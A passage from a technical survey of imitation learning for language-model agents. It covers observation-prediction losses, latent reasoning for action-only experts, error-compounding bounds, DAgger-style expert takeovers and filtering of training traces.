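| 4B after fine-tuning | 4.5% | 4.4% | 16.9% | 18.0% |
| 4B after GRPO | 5.6% | 7.2% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| 8B after fine-tuning | 9.2% | 7.9% | 24.7% | 22.5% |
| 8B after GRPO | 12.3% | 11.0% | 23.6% | 27.0% |

At 4B, the action-only and ActObs models were almost equal after fine-tuning, but the ActObs model was ahead at every number of attempts after GRPO. At 8B, the ActObs model's pass@1 was 1.3 points lower and its pass@16 was 3.4 points higher. GRPO raised pass@1 by 3.1 points for both models, but it lowered the action-only model's pass@16 by 1.1 points and raised the ActObs model's by 4.5.

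The 8B gain at pass@16 is suggestive at best. The ActObs model solved 24 tasks at least once and the other model solved 21; five were solved only by the ActObs model and two only by the other. The published standard errors reflect chance in the 16 attempts, not differences between training runs or the choice of tasks. Even by this limited measure, the 3.4-point gain is only about 1.9 standard errors. The 1.3-point deficit in pass@1 after fine-tuning, which Zhang and colleagues treat as near-equality, is about 1.8 standard errors.

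The code-editing result is firmer. On aider-polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises unlike the training tasks, GRPO raised the action-only 4B model's pass@1 from 1.4% to 9.7% and the ActObs model's from 1.0% to 13.9%. The gap after GRPO was smaller at 8B, where the action-only model scored 12.7% and the ActObs model scored 14.2%.

Raising the weight $\lambda$ on observation tokens at 8B produced the same trade-off gradually. As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 0.05, 0.25 and 1, pass@8 after GRPO rose from 21.0% to 21.3%, 22.5% and 23.6%, while pass@1 fell from 12.3% to 11.4%, 11.0% and 11.0%. On these numbers, the ordinary mask is better for an 8B agent that gets one try at each task. Training on observations helps when the agent can try several times and something like a test suite can identify a successful attempt.

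### Gradients, entropy and controls

To explain the difference, Zhang and colleagues computed two gradients at intervals during fine-tuning, one for the action tokens and one for the observation tokens of the same 256 held-out traces. They measured the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity started at 0.83, so a step that improved the prediction of actions also improved the prediction of observations. Within 10 to 20 steps it fell to about 0.

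From then on, action-only training no longer reduced the observation loss. The observation gradient grew to about 41 times the length of the action gradient, partly because the action gradient shrank as the model fitted the actions. With ActObs, the observation gradient stayed at about half the length of the action gradient. The action-only model also ended up predicting terminal output worse than the original Qwen3 did. To first order, a small step at right angles to the observation gradient leaves the observation loss unchanged. This explains why training on actions stopped improving the model's predictions of observations, but something else must have made them worse.

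The second part of the explanation is entropy. After GRPO, the 8B ActObs model had an average next-token entropy of 0.78 on its own attempts, against 0.72 for the action-only model, and it had moved less from its starting point. The two models had about the same entropy on the first few tokens of a command, but the ActObs model had more on the arguments, options and file paths that follow. One task requires starting a virtual machine, and the default 128 MB of memory is too little for it to start. The successful ActObs attempt tried 128 MB, then 512 MB, then 1,024 MB, and none of the lower-entropy models' attempts went through that sequence.

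More randomness alone doesn't reproduce the effect. When the researchers raised the action-only model's sampling temperature from 0.60 to 0.64 to match the entropy, no pass@k score changed by more than 0.7 points and the model solved no additional tasks.

The timing of the observation loss mattered too. One 8B model trained on observations alone for one pass through the data, then on actions alone for a second pass. After GRPO it reached a pass@16 of 23.6%, the same as with no observation training. Another model used the observation loss for only the first 100 of the 781 fine-tuning steps, and its pass@8 after GRPO was 19.1%, below the 21.0% of the action-only model. A model that trained only on observations solved no tasks.

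Two further controls replaced the observations with other text. Terminal output from other traces cut pass@1 after fine-tuning from 7.9% to 3.7%, while unrelated server logs left it at 7.9%. The shuffled output evidently taught the model false consequences of actions, while the logs were different enough not to. But Zhang and colleagues scored both controls only after fine-tuning, and the benefit of ActObs appears only after GRPO, so their results don't rule out that GRPO would improve a model trained on irrelevant logs just as much. The logs did not raise the model's entropy as real observations did, which is some evidence against this.

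### Predicting observations during reinforcement learning

The observation loss can also go into reinforcement learning itself. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, add it to GRPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECHO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{env}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{env}}$ is the negative log-likelihood of the terminal output in the model's own attempts, divided by the length of the observations. The attraction is that failed attempts become useful. In their 8B setting, often fewer than 15% of attempts succeeded, but even a group with no successes contains error messages and file listings to learn from.

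ECHO needs a small weight $\lambda$ on the loss for predicting command output. It tried values between 0.001 and 0.2, and those from 0.01 to 0.05 worked. At 0.1 the policy stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 it could collapse into attempts whose output was easy to predict and useless. ActObs uses a weight of 1 without such a collapse. The two weights aren't directly comparable, because $\lambda$ in ECHO is relative to a policy-gradient loss on a different scale. The training setups also differ, because fine-tuning uses fixed traces, whereas in reinforcement learning a change in the model changes the commands it issues and therefore the output it has to predict.

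With $\lambda=0.05$, ECHO gave Qwen3-8B a pass@1 of 5.17% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 2.70% after GRPO alone. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 10.79% and 5.17%. Both scores roughly doubled, but from a very low base. With five attempts at each of the 89 tasks, the 8B model succeeded 23 times instead of 12. The third starting point was an 8B model already fine-tuned on about 15,000 expert traces. On 100 held-out tasks of the kind used in training, ECHO raised its score from 63.5% to 73.1%, but its successes on Terminal-Bench rose only from 34 to 35.

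Shrivastava and colleagues use that third model to ask how much of the value of expert traces comes from familiarity with terminals. ECHO without any expert traces matched cloning followed by GRPO on the held-out tasks and recovered half of the benefit of cloning on Terminal-Bench. They suggest that the other half is strategy that terminal output doesn't teach, such as which command to try first and when to stop.

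In another experiment, one model was trained for 100 more steps on observations alone, with no reward. The best checkpoint from this training scored 10.0 points higher on a set of Python scripting tasks and 3.9 points lower on a set of broader shell tasks. Attempts with malformed tool calls had to be discarded before training, because the model might otherwise have learned to predict its own failures.

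Results elsewhere are less consistent. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, replacing GRPO with ECHO after ordinary action-only cloning lowered the 8B model's pass@1 from 12.3% to 9.6% but raised its pass@16 from 23.6% to 25.8%. In *Model What Matters*, Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried ECHO with a weight of 0.02 on questions that require several searches. It raised Qwen3-8B's score from 35.8% to 38.2% but lowered Qwen3-1.7B's from 18.9% to 17.7%.

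### Output that nobody could predict

One likely cause of the mixed results is that much of what a tool returns is arbitrary. For example, a shopping site's results page contains product identifiers that a model couldn't guess however well it understood the site. The standard loss produces its largest gradients on these tokens because the model gives them little probability.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, replace the loss $-\log p$ with $1-p$ for observation tokens, where $p$ is the model's probability for the recorded token. As in DFT, this makes unlikely tokens affect training less, which is a drawback for an expert's tool calls but useful for random identifiers. Their method, PaW, also drops observation tokens whose probability is above 0.2 and uses only the 75% of steps at which the model was least certain of its action.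 It reduces the weight of the observation loss from 1 towards 0 as a group of attempts earns more reward.

They tested it on ALFWorld, the household simulation, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. These are the success rates for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| GRPO with PaW | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| PaW with the standard loss on observations | 68.5% | 57.2% |
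| PaW with observations shuffled between actions | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| PaW with random tokens as observations | 69.8% | 60.8% |

With the standard loss, PaW ended below GRPO alone. The differences are smaller than the spread between training runs (about 4 to 5 points for GRPO), so the result is better evidence that the standard loss removed the benefit than that it did harm. That variant also used weights of up to 1, far above the range that worked for ECHO, so it doesn't test the standard loss at a low weight.

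The last two rows show a comparison missing from the work on ActObs, in which models predicted mismatched or meaningless text during reinforcement learning. This gave little or no benefit, so the gain seems to come from learning what actions do. PaW helped most where reward was scarcest. Llama-3.2-3B succeeded on 4.0% of WebShop tasks after GRPO alone and on 62.2% with PaW. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 3 points on ALFWorld and 4 on WebShop.

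Ran and colleagues select whole sentences or page elements to train on instead of adjusting the loss on each token. They show the model one sentence of a search result at a time and measure how likely that sentence makes the response the model wrote next. Only sentences that score well above the average for that observation become training targets. This raised Qwen3-1.7B to 22.1% on the multi-search questions, above both GRPO and ECHO. They acknowledge that a sentence can make the response likely without having caused it. If the response is wrong, the method would select sentences that support the mistake.

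### Scoring the expert's reasoning

The expert's turns usually contain reasoning as well as a command, and the mask normally scores both. If $z$ is the reasoning and $a$ now stands for the command alone, the loss for one step is

$$-\log p_\theta(z\mid s)-\log p_\theta(a\mid s,z).$$

The first term teaches the model to write the kind of reasoning the expert wrote, and the second teaches it to choose the expert's command given that reasoning. The first term usually covers far more tokens. With 250 tokens of reasoning and a 20-token command, averaging the loss over all tokens gives the command 7% of the weight.

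Masking the expert's reasoning would restrict the loss to the command tokens. The model would then learn to choose commands given the expert's reasoning, but in use it would have to rely on its own. Deleting the reasoning from the trace avoids this mismatch, but trains the model to produce a command from the state without reasoning first.

Even when the loss includes the reasoning tokens, the student learns to imitate only the text of the expert's reasoning. If the expert chose a command for some other reason and wrote a plausible justification, the student learns to write plausible justifications. A low loss doesn't show whether the student has learned the expert's actual reasons or only how to write such justifications, because it measures only how well the student predicts the expert's words.

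### When the expert left only actions

Many experts record no reasoning at all. A poker solver, for example, computes near-optimal probabilities for folding, calling and raising, but it produces no explanation. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, treat the missing reasoning as a *latent variable*, meaning something that affects the data but doesn't appear in it. The student should give the expert's action a high probability after averaging over everything it might have thought first:

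$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_e(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[\log\sum_z p_\theta(z\mid s)\,p_\theta(a\mid s,z)\Big].$$

Nobody can compute a sum over all possible texts, so the method samples promising ones. The student model first reads the state together with a rough description of the expert's choice, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls", and writes eight explanations of why that choice is right. Each explanation then gets a score for how much it helps the student find the expert's action without the description:

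$$\Delta(z)=\log p_\theta(a\mid s,z)-\log p_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Suppose the student gives the expert's action a probability of 0.2 without an explanation. An explanation that raises this to 0.6 scores $\log 3\approx1.1$, while one that lowers it to 0.1 scores −0.69. LeAct averages the score over the expert's possible actions and keeps at most the two best explanations for each state, provided they score above zero. It then fine-tunes the student to write the explanation followed by the expert's probabilities. It also trains the student to write such explanations from the description, and repeats the cycle up to three times.

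The derivation weights each explanation by $e^{\Delta(z)}$ times a second factor, $p_\theta(z\mid s)/q(z\mid s,a)$, where $q$ is the probability of writing the explanation after seeing the expert's choice. This factor is small for reasoning that the student would never have produced without knowing the answer. LeAct omits it, and with it the formula's protection against hindsight. An explanation that simply announced the right move would score very well on $\Delta$. The rough wording of the description is meant to limit this. Explanations that quoted the solver's exact probabilities did not score higher than the rest, but performance on situations outside the training data is better evidence.

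Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the student and compared LeAct with two alternatives. Direct imitation trains the student on the expert's actions with no reasoning. Expert iteration has the student reason without seeing the answer, then keeps the attempts that come closest to the expert. The first two rows below give the KL divergence from the expert on unseen situations (lower is better). The third gives the share of blocks that a simulated robot placed correctly on unseen tasks.

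| Test | Direct imitation | Expert iteration | LeAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em (a simplified poker), unseen card ranks | 2.110 | 2.071 | 0.716 |
| Flop hold'em (a much larger poker game), unseen situations | 0.0145 | 0.0053 | 0.0019 |
| BuilderBench (block stacking), unseen tasks | 39.8% | 43.6% | 57.8% |

In Flop hold'em, LeAct also won about 0.06 big blinds (the game's basic forced bet) per hand against each of the two alternatives. In a version of Leduc with only about 4,000 situations, direct imitation was enough, since the model could memorise the solver's table. Choosing explanations at random instead of by $\Delta$ led to worse play, so the choice of explanations matters, not just their presence.

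Qwen3-8B couldn't write useful poker reasoning at first, so both LeAct and expert iteration still started from examples written by a stronger language model.

BuilderBench is the closest of these tests to ordinary agent traces, because its expert data consists of single actions from successful attempts by stronger language models. The data doesn't include the expert's probabilities, so LeAct can't compute $\Delta$ in the same way. Instead, it scores an explanation by whether the student then takes the same action as the expert. On tasks with successful examples in the training data, LeAct made the least progress of the methods in a typical attempt but the most in the best of 64 attempts.

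Recorded human clicks would be even harder to explain. If a click depended on knowledge missing from the state, an explanation that leads to the same click would have to be guessed or made up.

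## How errors build up over long traces

Teacher forcing scores the model only in states the expert reached. If a software agent acting on its own opens the wrong file at step 3, its history at step 4 contains that file and may not resemble any expert trace. Researchers call this mismatch between the states in training and the states in use *distribution shift*, or covariate shift.

Even when errors are independent, they become hard to avoid over a long task. A model that picks a good action 99% of the time gets through 50 steps without an error in $0.99^{50}\approx61\%$ of runs, and through 100 steps in 37%. The damage depends on what happens after an error. If each error wastes only one step, a 50-step run loses half a step on average. If the first error ruins that step and every later one, the average loss is 10.9 steps. Over 100 steps, the smaller loss doubles to one step, while the larger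 one more than triples to 37.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) formalized this worry in a theorem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and a trace has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the student disagrees with the expert at step $t$, in the states the expert reaches. Let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over the $T$ steps, which is the error rate that a test on held-out expert traces would measure.

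Now let the student act. Until its first disagreement with the expert it does exactly what the expert would have done, at the same cost. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. From there on the test on expert traces says nothing about the student, so assume the worst, a cost of 1 at each of the $T-t+1$ steps that remain. Then

$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\;=\;T^2\epsilon.$$

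One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps where the model can make an error, and the other from the number of steps that a single error can spoil. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $T=50$, the bound is 25 steps, more than twice the 10.9 above, because it covers the case where all the errors happen at the start.

A student that rarely errs on expert traces can still lose much of the available reward. In the lecture slides *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, Janson (2024) gives an example with three states. From the start state, one action leads to a good state that gives 1 point per step, and the other leads to a bad state that gives none. The expert always goes to the good state. Suppose the student chooses wrongly half the time in the start state but copies the expert perfectly in the good state. Its error rate averaged over the expert's 50 steps is only 1%. But when it reaches the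 bad state, it keeps choosing wrongly there, so it loses an average of 24.5 of the 49 available points. Tests on expert traces can't reveal what the student does in the bad state, because no expert trace contains it.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an older example that is closer to teacher forcing. A predictor errs 1% of the time when it reads the correct previous output, but it can average 9.4 mistakes in a sequence of 50 when it reads its own outputs.

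### Asking the expert about the student's states

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a student on the expert's traces.
2. Let the student act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data, train a new student on everything, and go back to step 2.

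In step 3, the expert only labels the states, while the student's actions still determine which states the run visits. In early rounds, the expert can also take some of the actions, because a poor student may reach states that a better one would never visit.

The guarantee uses two quantities. Let $\epsilon$ now be the student's disagreement rate in its *own* states, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Compare a run in which the student takes the first $t$ steps and the expert takes the rest with a run in which the student takes only the first $t-1$. They differ in who chooses one action, and that difference costs at most $u$ times the probability of a disagreement at step $t$. Adding up these differences from $t=1$ to $T$ gives

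$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;u\,T\,\epsilon.$$

If the expert can undo a mistake in two extra steps, then a 1% error rate over 50 steps adds at most one step on average, compared with 25 under the quadratic bound. But some mistakes are permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Then $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic again.

The two error rates also differ. A student may find the expert's corrections harder to copy than its ordinary traces, which would raise $\epsilon$. The expert also has to be available to label states. In Super Mario Bros., one of the two games that Ross and colleagues used as tests, the expert was a near-optimal planning program that could label any number of states, but a human expert would be willing to label far fewer.

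### A bound that does not grow with length

For over a decade the quadratic bound was the standard argument against plain behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra weakened that argument considerably in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given, while they analysed how small the error becomes when training maximises the likelihood of $n$ expert traces. Their bound on the squared Hellinger distance between the student's traces and the expert's is $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, which doesn't contain the trace length $T$.

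For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, it takes only a little algebra to turn this into a bound on reward. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the student departs from the expert at any point in a run. The squared distance is then at least $2-2\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which is at least $\rho$. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the student can lose at most $R_{\max}$ in the runs where it departs, and nothing in the others:

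$$\text{lost reward}\;\le\;R_{\max}\,\rho\;\le\;\frac{2R_{\max}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

In the earlier example with a million candidates and 1,000 traces, the bound was 0.034, so the student departs from the expert in at most 3.4% of runs, whether a run has 5 steps or 500.

This is consistent with Janson's example because minimizing log loss would never have selected that student. The student gives the expert's first action a probability of 0.5, so the likelihood of 20 expert traces under it is at most one in a million, compared with 1 under a perfect copy of the expert. An average error rate of 1% can hide a 50% error rate at one important step, but the negative log-likelihood includes the full penalty for that error on every trace. More generally, longer traces contain more labels, and under these assumptions the error per step falls about as fast as the number of steps rises. A student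 that departs from the expert in 3.4% of 50-step runs has an error rate of about 0.07% per step.

The result depends on three assumptions. The set of candidate policies must contain the expert. The same parameters must serve at every step, because a separate policy for each step would make both $\log|\Pi|$ and the bound $T$ times as large. The third assumption is the scale of the reward, which sets $R_{\max}$. $R_{\max}$ is 1 if a run simply passes or fails, but $T$ if every step can earn a point, in which case the bound grows with length, though linearly instead of quadratically.

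If the expert varies, even a perfect copy would sometimes act differently from the recording, so $\rho$ is no longer a useful measure. A general inequality still limits the lost reward to at most $R_{\max}$ times the Hellinger distance, rather than its square. This bound still doesn't contain $T$, but it shrinks at the slower $1/\sqrt n$ rate. Taking the square root turns 0.034 into 0.18, and getting back to 0.034 would take about 30,000 traces instead of 1,000.

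Foster and colleagues also proved that, for deterministic experts, online methods such as DAgger cannot in general improve on cloning with log loss unless further assumptions are made about the candidate policies. In their experiments on two control tasks, one of them an Atari game, the gap between the student's performance and the expert's did not grow with the length of the run.

### When the student cannot copy the expert

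Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, dropped the assumption that the candidates include the expert, which researchers call *misspecification*. Some candidate is still the closest to the expert. The question is how much further away the trained student can end up, even with unlimited data. They write the guarantee as

$$D_H^2(\text{student},\text{expert})\;\le\;C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_H^2(\pi,\text{expert})+(\text{an error that vanishes with more data}),$$

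and for log loss, the factor $C$ grows in proportion to $T$.

Suppose training must select one of two student models for 50-step tasks, and neither model copies the expert perfectly.

| Student | Probability it gives each of the expert's actions | Expected loss per trace | Runs that depart from the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchy | 1 on 99.9% of tasks, 0.01 on the other 0.1% | 0.23 | 0.1% |
| Fuzzy | 0.996 on every task | 0.20 | 18% |

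Training selects the fuzzy student because the loss, like forward KL in general, penalizes near-zero probabilities much more severely than small errors everywhere. Training would still select the fuzzy student if traces had 5 steps instead of 50, but that student would depart in only 2% of runs, so the wrong choice does more harm on longer traces.

The damage can be unlimited, since a candidate that gives one of the expert's actions zero probability has an infinite loss. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore also need a cap $W$ on how many times more probable an action can be under the expert than under a candidate, and $C$ grows with $\log W$ too. If the teacher's probabilities are available, mixing them into the loss removes the need for this cap.

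The dependence on $T$ is harder to remove. For any method that minimises a sum of losses over steps or tokens, $C$ must grow at least in proportion to $T$ in some cases. The proof also covers some interactive methods, including a predecessor of DAgger. But it uses a construction in which the best candidate's error is only $2^{-T}$, so it is weak evidence about students whose errors are already large. The ρ-estimator, a different method, keeps $C$ constant. It compares candidates in pairs through a bounded function of their likelihood ratio over the whole trace, so one terrible trace can't dominate the comparison. But it has to search over pairs of candidates, which is impractical for a large network. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm gets close to a constant $C$ even for a simple family of linear models.

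*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) qualifies this result. If we measure error by KL divergence over the whole trace instead of Hellinger distance, the extra error from misspecification doesn't grow with length, although the error from limited data does. Both results can be true because they use different measures of error. In the example, the fuzzy student is closer to the expert in KL divergence, and training finds the best student by that measure. Someone who deploys an agent probably cares more about the share of runs that go wrong, which Hellinger distance reflects more closely.

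### Which assumptions fit language models

Parameter sharing holds because the same network generates every token. The assumption about rewards also holds for the many agent tasks that end in a pass or a fail.

The candidates probably don't include the expert if a small student imitates a much stronger teacher, or if the expert acts on information that the student can't read. The assumption that they do is more plausible when the student is about as large as its teacher and sees the same information about the task. When the assumption fails, $T$ is arguably the number of tokens rather than actions, so it can reach tens of thousands.

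Experts are rarely deterministic either. Teacher models usually sample their text, and the wording of their reasoning varies a lot even when their commands do not. Most of that variation probably has little effect on success.

The horizon-independent bound is also useless as a numerical forecast. A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that $\log|\Pi|$ is about $9\times10^{10}$, and no collection of agent traces is large enough to bring the bound below 1. The theorem does give a reason to think that the length of a trace alone need not make imitation fail.

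The quadratic bound is too pessimistic about what follows an error, because it assumes that the model cannot recover in any state the expert never visited. A pretrained language model has been trained on many error messages followed by fixes, and its own history usually contains evidence of what went wrong. Almost every state in a long text history is new to the model, including those on the expert's path, and a new state does harm only if the model acts worse in it.

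### Drift and task success in real agents

Lauffer, in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured drift in software agents directly. The researchers collected attempts by the expert and by students trained to imitate it. They used a text-embedding model to convert each attempt's history up to a given turn into a vector, fitted a Gaussian distribution to the vectors at each turn, and computed the divergence between the student's distribution and the expert's. This divergence grew steadily over the attempt. The divergence within a pool of expert attempts stayed close to zero, so the growth did not come only from attempts spreading out over time.

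The curves for students with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters were very similar. If the drift came mainly from students being too small to copy the expert, the larger one should have drifted less. The measure doesn't distinguish a worse approach from a merely different one, though, and Lauffer notes that a student can drift a long way without making an outright mistake.

A more worrying result is that predicting expert traces better does not always make a model a better agent. In *Fine-Tuning Web Agents* (2024), Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on successful traces from two larger models. They tested it mainly on WorkArena, a set of office tasks such as filling in forms on a business platform. They tried several learning rates and tracked both the likelihood of expert traces and the success rate. On new configurations of tasks from the training set, the learning rate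 that produced the worst predictions of expert traces produced the best agent. On entirely new tasks, all the learning rates ended with similar likelihoods, but one of the models had lost almost all ability to do the tasks.

Caccia and colleagues suggest two causes, distribution shift and the forgetting of reasoning skills from pretraining. Their error analysis supports forgetting. They followed one failing model through three checkpoints. It performed best after 5,120 training samples. By 10,240 it had stopped writing out its reasoning and completed only one task. On every instance of one task, it began by clicking an element called "a324", which it had copied from an example in the prompt. Because this was its first action, a build-up of earlier errors cannot explain the failure. The study is therefore good evidence that likelihood on expert traces is a poor guide to task success, but weak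 evidence that compounding errors are the reason.

### Experts that continue the student's attempts

A stronger test of distribution shift is whether training on expert actions in the student's own states beats training on more expert traces. DAgger trains this way, but applying it directly to language models is awkward. The expert gives a single action at each state, so it has to process a different long history each time. It also never finishes an attempt, so there is no final result to check with, for example, unit tests.

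*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) therefore has the student begin an attempt and the expert finish it, taking over at a random step with the student's history. The researchers masked the student's part during training because including it made the results worse. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs with tests for the fixes. Lauffer reports that these corrections beat pure cloning at both sizes, and that a mixture of corrections and ordinary expert traces did best, with a gain of several percentage points for the 32-billion-parameter model.

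Training the student on traces it had written entirely itself often made it worse, even though the researchers had kept only traces that passed every test. Passing traces could still contain bad habits, such as repeating an action or reading files for no reason. So the traces need good actions as well as states the student reaches on its own.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. The student and the teacher take turns at random within an attempt, and the teacher supplies the labels. It also reports consistent gains on held-out software tasks for students with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

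Running a strong teacher from the middle of a long history is expensive, and neither of these comparisons establishes whether corrections are worth the cost. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* compares five recipes and counts the full cost, including teacher-written text that the researchers discarded.

| Recipe | Where the teacher starts | How long it continues | What training keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
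| Pure-BC | At the beginning of the task | To the end | Everything |
| OP-Short | At a random step of a student's attempt | A few steps at most | Everything |
| OP-Full | At a random step of a student's attempt | To the end | Everything |
| OP-Success | At a random step of a student's attempt | To the end | Only continuations that succeed |
| OP-Critical | At a random step of a *failed* student's attempt | To the end | Only continuations that succeed |

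Each experiment started with a student cloned from a seed set of full demonstrations. The researchers then collected either more demonstrations or takeovers, and trained a new student from the base model on the seed data plus the additions. The three benchmarks were HotpotQA, whose questions need several searches; OpenThoughts-TB-Dev, which has 70 command-line tasks; and ALFWorld, the household simulation. The table gives the shortest takeovers that clearly beat the first clone and at least matched the best clone. Gains are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

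| | HotpotQA | TB-Dev | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
| Most steps allowed | 5 | 32 | 50 |
| Length of takeover | 2 steps | 3 steps | To the end |
| Gain over the first clone | 1.55 (1.19 to 1.91) | 7.65 (1.77 to 13.65) | 3.96 (1.45 to 6.53) |
| Gain over the best clone | 0.50 (0.14 to 0.86) | 5.43 (0.43 to 10.41) | 1.12 (−1.49 to 3.82) |
| Teacher cost saved against the best clone | 20% | 83% | 5% |

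The gain on HotpotQA is clear but tiny, and on ALFWorld takeovers have no clear advantage over more demonstrations. In both cases the extra demonstrations repeated the same training tasks (1,000 for HotpotQA and only 32 for ALFWorld), which limits what cloning could gain from them. The TB-Dev result is the most impressive, because takeovers on 760 old tasks did better than extra demonstrations on new tasks, even with up to ten times as many tasks as in the seed set. The final student trained on 1,520 examples, the same number as the first clone, so the gain doesn't come from training on more examples. But the interval for the gain nearly reaches zero, and the researchers chose the length of the takeovers by their test scores.

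If compounding errors were the only reason takeovers help, takeovers would probably help most on the longest tasks. They helped more on TB-Dev than on ALFWorld, even though ALFWorld allows more steps. But the two benchmarks used different students and teachers, so this is not strong evidence either way.

The best length for a takeover depends partly on prices. The teacher must read the student's whole history at full price when it takes over, but for each further step it can reuse most of that work at about a tenth of the price. On TB-Dev, three-step takeovers raised the total teacher cost by 11% over single steps and the score by 7.8 points. A single action may also be too short to show how to recover from a mistake. Continuing to the end adds little, because the later states result more from the teacher's actions than from the student's. On HotpotQA, two or three steps scored within a tenth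 of a point of full continuations. ALFWorld needed longer takeovers. Three steps scored 3.8 points below full continuations, and five steps scored 1.8 points below, a difference within the noise.

OP-Critical saves money by not using the teacher on the student's successful attempts. Compared with OP-Full, it cut the teacher cost by 30% on HotpotQA and 42% on ALFWorld. Its accuracy was 0.5 points lower on HotpotQA and 1.4 points lower on ALFWorld, where the interval for the difference includes zero. Keeping only the first three teacher steps on HotpotQA recovered 0.3 points. The later steps may come from attempts in which the teacher struggled.

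The earlier comparison with reverse KL on ALFWorld helps separate the effect of training in the student's states from the effect of the teacher's actions, because both methods train in the student's states but only takeovers supply the teacher's actions. On unseen households, the first clone succeeded 71.5% of the time, reverse KL reached 72.9% at best, and three-step takeovers reached 77.2%. On HotpotQA, single-step takeovers reached 50.4% accuracy in the equivalent of 0.37 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, needed 1.67 hours to pass that score from the same starting point. All these takeover results come from a single round of collection. DAgger's guarantee depends on many rounds, and it is not known how much a second or third round would add here.

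## Filtering traces for correct and useful steps

Having an expert take over a student's attempts is expensive, and most training sets are files of finished attempts. Some of those attempts failed, and even the successful ones contain mistakes. The loss treats every scored token as a target, so it trains the student to reproduce the file's mixture of good and bad actions. Removing the bad ones does not always help. In one experiment, students got worse when researchers threw the failed traces away.

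### When one recorded action in five is wrong

Suppose a state allows two actions, and the expert took the right one in 80% of the traces and the wrong one in 20%. If the student gives the right action a probability of $p$, its expected loss in this state is

$$\ell(p)=-0.8\log p-0.2\log(1-p).$$

The derivative of the loss, $-0.8/p+0.2/(1-p)$, is zero at $p=0.8$, so the student learns to choose wrongly a fifth of the time. A pretrained model that already chose correctly 95% of the time would lower its loss from 0.64 to 0.50 by dropping to 80%. More traces of the same kind don't help, because they only make the student's estimate of the 80% more precise. In a task with ten such states, the student would choose correctly in all ten in 11% of attempts.

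Sampling at a lower temperature hides some of the damage. At a temperature of 0.6, the student would choose wrongly 9% of the time, and it would never do so if it always took its most likely action. But this works only in states where the expert was usually right. Where the expert usually made the same mistake, a low temperature makes that mistake more frequent.

One mistake in every five steps is a realistic rate for failed traces. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a manual check of 20 failed traces, in which at most 24% of the steps were mistakes. At least three quarters of the steps were therefore fine, which is the main argument for keeping such traces.

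A trace that ends in success can still contain steps that aren't worth copying. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), which concerns data for software agents, argues that a trace is worth no more than its weakest step, because a final patch that passes the tests does not make up for invented reasoning or pointless searches before it. That claim is too strong for this loss, which is a sum over steps, so the model still learns from the nine good steps in a trace that has one bad one.

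### Filters on outcomes, steps and tasks

An outcome filter keeps or drops whole traces. Training on the successful traces is called rejection sampling fine-tuning, or filtered behaviour cloning. For software, the check is usually a set of unit tests. *Iris* (2026) keeps a search agent's trace only if the attempt ends properly and a language model judges that its answer matches a reference.

Bayes' rule gives the effect on the recorded actions. If $\pi_e$ is the expert's policy, then among the successful traces that pass through state $s$, action $a$ has the frequency

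$$\pi_{\text{kept}}(a\mid s)=\pi_e(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}.$$

In the example, suppose the expert succeeds 60% of the time after the right action and 30% after the wrong one. Keeping only the successful traces raises the odds of right to wrong actions from 4:1 to 8:1, so the share of wrong actions falls from 20% to 11%. An outcome filter therefore removes mistakes only to the extent that they lower the chance of success. If the expert always recovered from the wrong action, its share would stay at 20%.

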